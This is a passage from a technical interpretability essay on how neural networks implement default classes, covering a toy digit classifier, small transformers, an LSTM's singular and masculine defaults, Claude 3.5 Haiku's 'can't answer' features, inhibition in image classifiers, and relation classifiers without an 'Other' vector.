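| The clue itself | −50 | 6,375 | 0 | 1 |
| Blank (all black) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| The class 0 band | 60.9 to 135.7 | −7,762 to −17,305 | 110.9 to 185.7 | 0 |
| Random noise | about 342 | about −43,600 | about 392 | 1 |
| All white | 684 | −87,210 | 734 | 1 |
| The inverted clue | 734 | −93,585 | 784 | 1 |

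The blank image scores 0 whatever the clue looks like, because every pixel's brightness is 0. Since 0 is above −7,762, the rule puts the image in class 1. It lies more than halfway from the edge of the band to the clue, so it isn't a borderline case. A blank image is about the clearest example of "everything else" we could choose, yet by this rule it counts as similar to a 1. A thin 1 on a black background is mostly black, so most of the resemblance comes from the absence of ink outside the stroke.

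Each pixel in the noise images has a random brightness between 0 and 255. The score varies by only about 1,000 from one such image to the next, and the nearest edge of the class 0 band is about 26,000 away, so practically every noise image belongs to class 1. The predictions for noise and for the white image hold as long as the clue's stroke covers less than about a third of the image, so they don't depend on the guess of 50 pixels.

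The class 0 band covers less than a tenth of the possible range of scores. It contains about half of the MNIST images only because ordinary digits have a moderate amount of ink.

Some images that look nothing like digits fall inside the band. A uniform grey image falls inside it if its brightness is between 9% and 20% of full white. A photograph shrunk to the same size would usually need about the same average brightness, like that of a night scene, and the classifier would assign most brighter photographs to class 1.

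These are predictions of the fitted rule, and neither Casper nor StefanHex reports running the network on a blank, white or noisy image. The network might depart from the rule on such images because they are so unlike its training data. Casper concluded that his other network, the transformer, had learned to label points by interpolating from nearby ones instead of finding his rule. If the digit classifier did something similar, its answers on images unlike any digit could be arbitrary.

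The solvers did run the inverted clue, an almost entirely white square with a thin dark stroke that is unlike any digit in MNIST. It lined up with the left arm of the V, where the images belong to class 1. The all-white image differs from it only on the stroke, so the network would probably treat the two alike. The blank image is harder to predict because it gives the convolutional layers nothing to respond to. It would reach class 1 only if the biases alone kept the 1 detectors active. Those detectors would then be partly detecting the absence of ink, since they would be active because no ink suppressed them.

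## Language models that fall back on a default answer

The digit classifier is one small network with an artificial task, and other networks might build a default differently. Language models provide several more cases. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, but often only two are serious candidates, such as "he" and "she". The difference between their logits is then equivalent to the logit difference in a two-class network.

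### Subtraction with a default plus sign

The model most similar to the digit classifier is a one-layer transformer that learned two-digit subtraction. It reads a problem such as 46 − 16 = and has to output a sign, + or −, before the number. An answer of zero counts as positive. The first number is at least as large as the second in 5,050 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so + is correct for 50.5% of problems. The model gets the sign right 98.5% of the time.

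It finds the sign in three steps. First, its attention heads bring *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign. One head attends only to *a*, another only to *b*, and the remaining two each lean towards one of them. Second, the heads pass the two numbers to a layer of 512 neurons with opposite signs, so many neurons receive a total that depends on *b* − *a*. For one typical neuron, the total is roughly

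$$0.024\,(b - a) + 0.126.$$

Third, the neurons apply ReLU, so this one outputs zero when *a* exceeds *b* by more than about 5, and its activation grows steadily as *b* increases relative to *a*. Most of the important neurons both raise the − logit and lower the + logit. When *a* is larger, the + logit stays near 20 and the − logit near 0. As *b* increases relative to *a*, the + logit falls and the − logit rises by a similar amount.

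The model's author zeroed the internal representations of both numbers to see what the model does without evidence. The + logit was then 18.6 and the − logit 6.21, so the model answered + every time and scored 50.5%.

The lead of 12.4 for + is far too large to support the author's suggestion that the model is hedging because + is slightly more common. That lead makes + about 240,000 times as probable as −, while odds of 50.5 to 49.5 would need a lead of only 0.02. A simpler explanation is that training never included a problem without numbers, so it never pushed the model towards sensible odds for one.

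According to the author, the model learns to detect a negative outcome and does little to detect a positive one. One ablation result complicates this account. The author identified 270 neurons whose totals change noticeably with *a* − *b*. Setting these to zero cut accuracy to 12.7%, while setting the other 242 to zero barely affected the sign.

If those 270 neurons only detected negative outcomes and had zero activation otherwise, removing them would have left the model answering + by default. Its accuracy would then have been about 50.5%, because + is the right answer to about half of all problems. The ablated model was right on only 12.7% of problems, so it can have answered + on at most about a quarter of those where + was correct, which means the ablation had largely removed the default too.

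The author doesn't pursue this result, so what follows is an inference. The 270 neurons must supply part of the lead that + has on ordinary positive problems. Some of them may be active on every problem, because a neuron whose total contains a large enough constant always activates, and its activation changes only slightly with the numbers in the problem. If such a neuron's weights favour +, it works like a bias towards the default class and carries almost no evidence for it, so zeroing the neuron removes part of the default.

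Another possible explanation is that some of the 270 neurons detect positive outcomes. The author chose the neurons by how steeply their totals change, regardless of direction, so some may respond when *a* is larger. The flat + logit counts against this, because such detectors should raise it as *a*'s lead grows. Plotting the activations of every neuron that favours + would help to decide, since a resting activation should be nearly constant and a detector's should rise.

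The fall in accuracy to 12.7% is also odd, because a model that always gave the same sign would score about 50%. The ablated model must have picked the wrong sign far more often than the right one, or have often produced something that wasn't a sign, such as a number. In the second case, the resting activations also help keep both signs ranked above the number tokens. The digit classifier couldn't make this second kind of error because it has only two outputs.

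### Satisfiability and brackets

The satisfiability transformer is a clearer case of the default rule. As described earlier, its 34 relevant neurons all push towards "satisfiable", and a nearly constant signal from attention pushes the other way. Palumbo and colleagues found that attention lowered the "satisfiable" logit on every formula in their test set, always by less than 6, and that each neuron raises it by more than 2.9 per unit of activation. The model therefore answers "unsatisfiable" when all 34 neurons are inactive, and a single neuron with an activation slightly above 2 is enough to reverse that answer.

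Palumbo and colleagues compare this last step to a logical OR because any one neuron can decide the answer, but in practice the neurons often have to work together. One neuron, for example, averages an activation of only about 1.5 on the formulas that a particular assignment satisfies, which may not be enough to decide the answer by itself. Several neurons tend to respond to the same formula, and their contributions add up.

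The output weights for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are exact opposites, apart from rounding. Weight decay favours this arrangement, and Palumbo and colleagues trained the model with strong weight decay.

Checking whether brackets are balanced looks like a similar task. The string () is balanced because every bracket has a partner in the right order, while )( is not. A three-layer transformer trained on this task appears to apply two tests. The first requires the string to start with an opening bracket and contain equal numbers of both kinds. The second requires that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left. A string that fails either test must be unbalanced, so "balanced" is the answer when neither test finds a fault.

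One attention head carries the result of the second test. It checks every position for a fault, and a single fault is enough to make it push towards "unbalanced". This makes the network sensitive, as an experiment with causal scrubbing showed. For each position, the experimenters replaced the head's input with the input from another string that had the same test result there. The network's output was then heavily biased towards "unbalanced", and its average loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, a typical probability of about 3% for the right answer.

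This happened because some of the replacements carried stray signs of a fault. With up to 40 positions, even a rare sign can become likely to appear at least once. For example, if each replacement had a 5% chance of carrying one, a string of 40 brackets would contain at least one 87% of the time. When an input belongs to a class only if no detector fires, a single false alarm removes it from the class, and no other detector can put it back.

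However, an algorithm that works by exclusion can be implemented by a mechanism that doesn't. The heads in the bracket transformer still seem to contribute to the output when a string passes. The experimenters kept one head's output on a balanced string and replaced everything else that reaches the final layer with values from random strings. On average the network still leaned towards "balanced", although about three quarters of the random strings were unbalanced. This suggests that the head's output adds evidence for "balanced" rather than merely adding none against it. So the bracket transformer is a weak example of a default, even though its task can be described in almost the same words as the satisfiability task.

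### Singular and masculine

The models so far learned a single artificial task. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for defaults in a language model trained on ordinary English from Wikipedia. The model was an LSTM, a kind of network common before transformers largely replaced it. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. At each word, small layers called gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. Each gate has its own biases, so constants enter the calculation at every word as well as in the output layer.

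Their method, contextual decomposition, splits a token's logit according to where it came from. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced the method in 2018, and Jumelet and colleagues generalized it. The analyst picks a phrase, such as the subject of the sentence, and divides every number in the memory into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. The logit is then

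$$z = D\beta + D\gamma + b,$$

where *D* stands for the output weights and *b* is the output bias.

The gates are not simple sums. ReLU and the similar functions in an LSTM mix their inputs, so there is no obvious way to say how much each one contributed. The method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. Suppose a word contributes 3 and a bias contributes −1 to a ReLU, whose output is 2. If the word comes first, it adds 3 and the bias then removes 1. If the bias comes first, it changes nothing, because ReLU turns −1 into 0, and the word then adds 2. On average, the word gets 2.5 and the bias gets −0.5, which sum to 2.

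The gates also multiply numbers, which produces many cross terms, such as the phrase's information passing through a gate that a bias holds open. Jumelet and colleagues' generalization lets the analyst choose which cross terms to count. They could therefore ask what the model would predict from the subject alone, from the gate biases alone, or from the subject without the gate biases' contribution.

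They first tested subject-verb agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb has to match "boys", not "car". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one.

| Subject and distracting noun | Whole model | Subject only | Gate biases only | Subject without gate biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, no distraction | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
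| Plural, no distraction | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

Jumelet and colleagues concluded that singular is the language model's default and that a plural verb requires evidence. When the model used only its gate biases, it nearly always predicted a singular verb in sentences with a distracting noun, whether the subject was singular or plural. Plural predictions depended on the subject, which was enough on its own to produce them.

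The last column shows that the model doesn't choose singular verbs only by default. If singular nouns carried no evidence of their own, removing the gate biases should have left the model with little preference for singular verbs, but it still chose correctly in 60% to 73% of the singular sentences. Singular nouns therefore count as evidence for singular verbs, though less decisively than plural nouns do for plural verbs.

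The singular default comes from constants that enter before the output bias and reach the output through the memory, much as the constant in the satisfiability model arrives through attention. The output bias, on average, favours plural verbs, so an interpreter who read only that bias would have concluded that plural was the default. For plural subjects without a distraction, the gate biases led to a plural verb in 32.7% of sentences with the output bias included, and in only 7.7% without it.

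For gender, the output and gate biases both favour "he". Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", where the next word could be "he" or "she". The output bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" by about 5. Together, the output and gate biases put "he" ahead in every sentence, including those that mention only women.

In sentences with two women, one noun alone was usually not enough to overcome this default. "He" stayed ahead in 77.2% of them with only the subject and in 88.8% with only the object, compared with 1.2% in the whole model. Without the output bias, either noun alone put "she" ahead about 99% of the time, so each noun did provide evidence for "she", but usually less than it needed to outweigh the bias.

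Weaker evidence usually did not overcome the default. When Jumelet and colleagues replaced the women with jobs that are only stereotypically female, such as nurse and housekeeper, the whole model preferred "he" in 84.6% of the sentences. With two stereotypically male jobs, it preferred "he" in every sentence. A default can therefore produce a social bias even when the model has learned the relevant association, because the association may be too weak to reverse the default answer.

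Class frequency explains only one of these two defaults. In the training text, "he" was nearly four times as common as "she", so the masculine default is also the majority class. But the default for verbs was singular, even though the plural verbs in the tests were more than five times as common as the singular ones. However, the plural form of an English verb is usually also its infinitive, so "greet" appears in "to greet" and "will greet" as well as after plural nouns. If the count included those uses, it doesn't show how often a verb directly followed a plural subject.

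The measured strength of a default also depends on how the method divides credit. In an earlier version of their analysis, Jumelet and colleagues followed Murdoch, Liu and Yu and always added the bias first when computing Shapley values, which gives biases more of the credit. With that choice, the subject without gate biases produced the right verb in 14.8% of sentences with two singular nouns, compared with 72.7% in the table. The direction of the default was the same under both methods. But the share of the singular answer that comes from a constant has no single value, for the same reason that moving a neuron's zero can shift credit between the neuron and a bias.

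Contextual decomposition also divides up the result of an ordinary run, so it doesn't show how the network would behave if someone removed the constants and let the effects carry through the rest of the sentence. An ablation would be a useful check. However, Jumelet and colleagues found similar results in a second LSTM.

### "Can't answer" as an active default

In all these cases, constants are at least partly responsible for the default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial transformer that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model acts as an assistant, it responds to a factual question by default by saying that it can't answer. Unlike class 0 in the digit classifier, this default has its own internal features.

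Neurons in large language models often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the work of the model's neurons using 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas or rhyming. The researchers drew a graph of which features promote or suppress which others for a given prompt. They then tested parts of the graph by changing the features' strength in the original model.

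When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it can't identify, the model apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so it starts out active whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. These receive input from a feature that responds to first names in general, which suggests that the model treats a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

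When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated features for known people and known answers, and these suppressed the default "can't answer" group. Because the default was off and other features promoted the word "basketball", the model gave that answer.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it output words like "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

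But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts relative to their ordinary activations to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. Their result is evidence that such a circuit exists, but it doesn't show how often models use one.

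The circuit resembles neuron C from the toy networks, except that neuron C favoured class 1, while the suppressed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku favour the default response, "can't answer". The model gives this response when nothing suppresses those features, and evidence for the other response works partly by suppressing them.

A chart like Ayonrinde's would show features for both responses in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it wouldn't show that one of them is the default. An interpreter could see that only from the connections into the "can't answer" features, or from those features' activity on many kinds of questions. So a model can have a default even when every class has its own features, and counting each class's features is not a reliable way to find a default.

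The default also depends on context. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball". They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which teaches a model to act as an assistant. Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to continue any text plausibly, and a guess is a plausible continuation. The assistant's default comes from features that are active in every conversation, so it behaves like a constant within conversations but disappears outside them.

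Here the default rule and the catch-all claim nearly coincide, because this default is meant to handle unfamiliar questions. But an unfamiliar question receives the default response only if it doesn't activate the features that suppress that default. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. Several of the features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The likely explanation is that the model had enough information to recognize the name but not to answer the question, and recognition alone weakened the default.

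Other work supports parts of this account. Lindsey and colleagues note that Ferrando and colleagues had already used a related method to find features for known and unknown entities, and shown that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. Those tests were in English, on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A later analysis of the same model found entity features that several languages share, spread across layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the entity features still affected its response. This fits the Karpathy example, since the features seem to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the answer is correct.

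These results support the claim that part of the circuit recognizes familiar names. They are weaker evidence that "can't answer" is active by default, because a model could have separate features for known and unknown names without either being the default. An experimenter could test this directly by removing both sets of features and checking whether the model still declines to answer. If it does, the format of the conversation is enough to produce that response.

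### English as the default language

Lindsey and colleagues describe a second default in the same model. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the calculation was the same in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three versions of the question. These features represent smallness, opposites and largeness, and other features then determine the language of the answer.

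At that last stage, the shared features for largeness tend to have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relies more on additional features that promote specific words in that language. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

This is closer to the digit classifier than the "can't answer" circuit is, because the other languages need more dedicated machinery than English does. But English has some too. Some features respond to an opening quotation mark in English text and indirectly help produce the English word. Their strongest negative connections include one to a feature that promotes "large" in languages such as French and lowers it in English. Suppressing that feature makes the English answer more likely. Someone looking only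 for features that directly promote English words would underestimate the role of these features.

The researchers also changed the language of the answer by replacing the features that identify the language of the question with those for another language. The model then gave the correct opposite in the new language. This shows that these features control the output language, but it doesn't test whether English is the default, because one set of features always replaced another. A more direct test would remove the language features from a French question without adding any others. If English is the default in the sense used for the subtraction model, the answer should be in English.

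## Neurons in image networks that respond to what is absent

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, evidence for an answer works partly by suppressing the features for "can't answer". Class 0 features might suppress the digit classifier's class 1 neurons in a similar way. Image networks are good for studying this because a researcher can paste a pattern suspected of suppressing a neuron into a picture and measure the effect.

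### What counts as an encoded absence

*What is Missing?* defines an encoded absence by comparing two inputs that are the same except that one contains some concept. A neuron with activation *z* encodes the absence of that concept if

$$z(\text{input with the concept}) < z(\text{input without it}).$$

The concept can be any family of patterns that affects the neuron in the same way, whether or not people have a name for it. The rest of the input matters too, since nothing can lower the activation of a ReLU neuron that is already at zero.

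This definition is broad. In the first toy network, the class 0 logit was 1.5 − A − B, which falls whenever A or B fires, so it encodes the absence of class 1 features even though class 0 is a constant default there. Upstream inhibition is more specific because it requires class 0 features to suppress the class 1 neurons.

Neuron C in the upstream toy, ReLU(2 − *f*), combined a negative weight from a class 0 detector with a constant that supplied the positive potential. Suppose the positive potential comes instead from *g*, which detects something in every training image and has an activation of 2 on all of them, so that C = ReLU(*g* − *f*). The two versions behave identically on familiar inputs. On an input that activates no detector, C is still 2 in the version with the constant and the network outputs class 1, but in the version with *g*, C is 0 and the network outputs class 0. To predict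 how a network with upstream inhibition classifies unfamiliar inputs, we therefore need to know where the positive potential comes from.

An encoded absence can even reverse which class seems to lack neurons. Suppose A and B from the first toy network sit one layer earlier, and the last hidden layer contains a single neuron:

$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - A - B), \qquad \text{logit difference} = 3 - 3D.$$

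When A and B are both silent, D is 1.5 and the logit difference is −1.5. As A + B rises to 1.5, D falls to 0 and the logit difference rises to 3, where it stays. The logit difference crosses zero when A + B is 0.5, as in the original network, so the two networks classify every input alike. But the only neuron in the last hidden layer now counts towards class 0, and an interpreter might conclude that "class 1 is everything else". Class 0 does have a dedicated neuron, but it detects only that A and B have low activations.

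### Earlier observations of inhibition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes inhibition in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons detect curves in a particular orientation. They receive positive weights from simpler detectors of similar curves and negative weights from detectors of curves in the opposing orientation. At a higher level, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over three layers before later neurons combine them. A neuron for left-facing heads so partly encodes the absence of a right-facing head.

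InceptionV1 also has detectors for black-and-white regions. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so they roughly compute "none of these colours is present". A class of black-and-white photographs could have its own neurons, and those neurons would respond almost entirely to the absence of colour.

These are cases of causal suppression, since a negative weight lowers a neuron's total input whenever the earlier neuron fires. But Olah and colleagues inferred the circuits from the weights. For many neurons, they multiplied the weights of two successive steps and ignored the ReLU between them. They did not test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but left that for later work.

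Other early work described neurons by the absence of concepts without showing that those concepts suppress them. *What is Missing?* describes a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas that marks where in each image a neuron is strongly active, then searches for the logical combination of labelled concepts that best matches those regions. The combination can include NOT. A neuron described as "bird and not sky" is active on regions labelled as birds and not on regions labelled as sky. This lack of overlap doesn't show that adding sky would lower the neuron's activation, because sky may have no effect on it.

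In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed explaining a classification partly by "pertinent negatives", things whose absence matters to the answer. *What is Missing?* reports that, for images, they worked only with black-and-white digits and treated black pixels as absence. That makes it hard to tell whether a network relies on a missing stroke or on the black pixels in its place.

### Why the usual methods miss absences

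An attribution method scores the parts of an input, so it doesn't score a concept that the input lacks. If a neuron for one dog breed is sensitive to another breed's snout, pictures of the first breed will usually contain no such snout to score.

Feature visualization searches for an image that makes a neuron as active as possible, so it removes anything that suppresses the neuron. The resulting image shows what excites the neuron but omits the concept whose absence the neuron encodes.

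*What is Missing?* proposes a change to each method. Non-target attribution scores the evidence for a class on images that belong to other classes. If the suppressing concept appears in one of those images, its score should be negative. Suppose we score *f* in the upstream toy against a baseline of 0. On a class 1 input, *f* is 0, so its score is also 0. On a class 0 input with *f* at 2, the logit difference falls from 4.5 at the baseline to −1.5, so *f* scores −6.

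This can fail when suppression is complete. For example, in the version where *g* supplies the positive potential, we can score a class 0 input with *g* = 2 and *f* = 3 against a baseline where both are 0. Neuron C outputs zero all the way from the baseline to the input, so *g* and *f* both get a score of zero. Scoring C's total before ReLU instead of the logit difference gives *g* +2 and *f* −3.

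Visualization by minimization also uses the neuron's total before the activation function. It searches for the image or image patch that makes this total as low as possible. The value after ReLU could not guide the search, because it is zero for every image that fails to activate the neuron.

### Two small networks

The researchers first tried both changes on a network they built by hand, based on a model of motion detection in fruit flies. It receives two consecutive frames and has one detector for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. Its first output subtracts the leftward signal from the rightward one, and its second averages them. If each detector's activation is 1 when its motion is present, rightward motion alone gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions gives 0 and 1.

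Standard attribution and visualization highlighted only rightward motion for the first output. Non-target attribution gave leftward motion a negative score, and the patch with the lowest activation showed leftward motion. This confirms that the methods can detect a response to absence that someone built into a network, but not that training produces such responses.

A second network, with learned weights, sorted small images of coloured dots by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image had between 8 and 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had two hidden channels, where a channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. One channel responded to green and the other to red and blue.

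The logit for "no green pixel" had a negative weight from the green channel and a positive weight from the other channel. It averaged 0.22 on images without green, and adding a green pixel lowered the average to −0.11. The network learned the construction in *What is Missing?* on its own, but training did not always converge, and the reported network is the best of five.

This task comes close to "class 0 is everything else", since the second class is defined only by having no green pixel. Yet a chart of the hidden layer would show a channel that favours that class. The red and blue pixels that activate the channel aren't evidence for either class, so it acts as a bias. Because the network has no actual biases, both logits are exactly 0 for an all-black image. That image belongs in the second class, but the tied logits don't favour either class. So even a class defined by absence need not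 be a catch-all.

### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

To find out whether larger networks encode absences, the researchers tested two convolutional classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a transformer classifier, ViT-B/16. All three were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel or neuron near the end of a network, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

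| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the neuron least | Patch that activates the neuron most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches had a small effect in the convolutional networks, so damage to the picture explains little of the drop there. For concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT, the average in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels. In ResNet-50 both averages were 0.15. Evidently, a concept that did not overlap with a channel's activity did not necessarily suppress that channel.

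*What is Missing?* reports that the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. It concludes that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. But the experimenters chose each patch because it gave that neuron a low value, so a drop in nearly every neuron isn't very surprising.

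The measure may also overstate the effect in the running network. With 64-pixel patches, the average in VGG19 fell to −0.38. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so the average must have been taken over the totals before ReLU, at every position in the image. A patch could lower that average by producing large negative totals at its own position, even if the neurons responding to the rest of the image stayed just as active. In that case, ReLU would remove most of the effect.

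An experiment on the network's answers avoids this problem. For every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel in the layer before the output and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that difference could have come from evidence for other classes in the patches. When the researchers kept every neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

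The remaining gap of 4.7 percentage points is the better estimate of the effect of suppression alone. It is probably an underestimate, because the patches targeted only one channel, but it is far smaller than the first comparison suggests.

### Whether the suppressors mean anything

In several ResNet-50 channels, the least activating patches came from classes related to the one the channel helped recognize. For example, a channel important for Border Collies was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Such suppression would help the network separate similar classes. However, the researchers picked three patches by hand from each set of eight, and the full sets were more varied.

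Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give reasons for caution. They argue that the purpose of negative weights can't be to produce a large negative total, because ReLU sets negative totals to zero. They also found that the least activating images in later layers often look arbitrary. They showed 48 people six images that strongly activated a feature in InceptionV1, then asked them to pick the most and least activating of nine new images. People could identify the most activating image for features in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at identifying the least activating image in the early layer than in the other two.

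Hamblin and colleagues instead look for images that both excite and inhibit a neuron, which they call maximally tense. They estimate how much each activation in an earlier layer contributes to the neuron's total, add up the positive and negative contributions separately, and select images where both sums are large. For a curve detector, some of these images contain a curve in the preferred orientation and an opposing curve elsewhere. The negative weights clearly matter in these images, because the neuron would be more active without them.

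Even a maximally tense image can mislead, because networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap (superposition). A neuron for one feature then also responds slightly to unrelated ones, and negative weights may cancel those responses. To demonstrate this, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

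The same thing may happen in InceptionV1. In its deeper layers, some images of dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles contributed strongly to at least 15 of 20 sampled features. So a class 0 feature might suppress a class 1 neuron because the network uses the feature as evidence against class 1, or because the two features overlap in an earlier layer and the network is correcting for that overlap.

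### A bias that moved to the other class

A final experiment in *What is Missing?* shows the risk of looking for evidence in only one class. The researchers trained networks to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, using photographs in which a coloured patch appeared with every benign lesion and no malignant one. They then tried to stop the networks from relying on the patch. One method penalized the patch's attribution for the benign logit. Another also penalized its attribution for the malignant logit, which is non-target attribution because the images with patches are benign.

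The table gives accuracy on test images, in percent. The last column counts only malignant lesions.

| Training | Patches on benign | No patches | Patches on malignant | Malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty on benign logit | 92 | 77 | 41 | 17 |
| Penalty on both logits | 89 | 81 | 59 | 43 |

When the penalty applied only to the benign logit, the patch still suppressed the malignant logit. The researchers describe this as a bias based on absence, in which the lack of a patch counts as evidence of malignancy. In a two-class network, though, this is equivalent to the original bias, because only the difference between the logits matters and a penalty on one logit doesn't stop the patch from changing the other.

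Penalizing both logits brought accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as a network trained without the bias. *What is Missing?* takes this as a sign that the bias is largely gone. The last column suggests that much of it remains, since the same network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43% with one. But the paper does not report how a network trained without the bias handles patches, and an unfamiliar patch might lower its accuracy too.

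### Minimizing a "1" detector

The same approach could show whether class 0 features suppress the "1" detectors in the digit classifier. StefanHex generated images that maximize each neuron. To minimize a "1" detector, one would instead search for the image that gives it the lowest total before any ReLU.

A search over all possible images would probably find the inverted clue, which is the image least like a 1 under the fitted rule. But the inverted clue activates the anti-1 detectors, so it belongs to class 1. Finding it would confirm that ink off the clue's stroke suppresses the "1" detectors, but the image would not be a feature of class 0.

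A more informative test would be to search real class 0 digits for the patches of ink that lower the detector's total most. Pasting each patch into a thin 1 would then show whether it turns off the detector without activating the anti-1 detectors. If a particular shape, such as a loop, did this much better than the same amount of ink elsewhere off the stroke, that shape would be a class 0 feature that acts by suppressing the detector. The fitted rule gives every pixel off the stroke the same weight, so it predicts that no shape will stand out.

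If no added ink lowered the total, the detector would be inactive on class 0 images because they lack whatever activates it, not because other ink suppresses it. A maximally tense image would help to distinguish these cases, because it contains enough of the "1" pattern to activate the detector by itself and enough other ink to stop it.

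## Classifiers deliberately built with no features for one class

Some designers build classifiers that define one class as the absence of the others and give it no evidence of its own. The digit classifier seems to have learned this arrangement without being designed to. Designers can measure the effect of the restriction by training an ordinary classifier on the same data and comparing the two.

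### An "Other" class without a vector

In *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks*, dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou (2015) trained a network to name the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence. For "the engine of the car", the correct answer is that the engine is a component of the car. Their dataset has 10,717 sentences, each labelled with one of nine relations or with a tenth class, Other, if it expresses none of the nine.

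The network turns a sentence into a list of 1,000 numbers. It scores each relation with a weighted sum of these numbers, using a vector of weights learned for that relation. One version also has a vector for Other. The version without one predicts Other only when every relation has a negative score.

The training loss makes zero a meaningful cutoff. If $s_+$ is the score of the correct relation and $s_-$ is the highest score among the wrong ones, the loss is

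$$\log\left(1 + e^{2(2.5 - s_+)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{2(0.5 + s_-)}\right).$$

The first term pushes the correct score above 2.5 and the second pushes the wrong score below −0.5. For a sentence labelled Other, only the second term applies. The loss for such a sentence is 3.05 if its highest relation score is 1, and 0.05 if that score is −2.

The table gives the results in percent. Precision is the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct, recall is the share of the class's sentences that the network labels correctly, and F1 combines the two.

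| Version | Nine relations: precision | Recall | F1 | Other: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other has a vector | 81.3 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Other has no vector | 83.7 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 52.0 | 48.7 | 50.3 |

Omitting the vector improved results on the nine relations and worsened them on Other. The network correctly identified the same share of Other sentences in both versions, but without the vector it mislabeled about 39% more relation sentences as Other. As dos Santos and colleagues point out, the relations' recall did not fall, so the version with the vector must also have misclassified most of these extra sentences, by assigning them the wrong relation.

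Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The official F1 leaves out Other, so a sentence given the wrong relation lowers the recall of one relation and the precision of another, while a sentence wrongly sent to Other only lowers recall. In both versions, the network assigned a relation to just over half of the Other sentences, so although the default rule described how the network chose Other, the relation detectors often fired when they shouldn't have.

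*Combining Recurrent and Convolutional Neural Networks for Relation Classification* (2016) treated Other the same way. *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling* (2020) later replaced the fixed cutoff with a learned one. Its network, ATLOP, computes a score for an extra "threshold" class and reports every relation that scores higher than that class, or "no relation" if none does.

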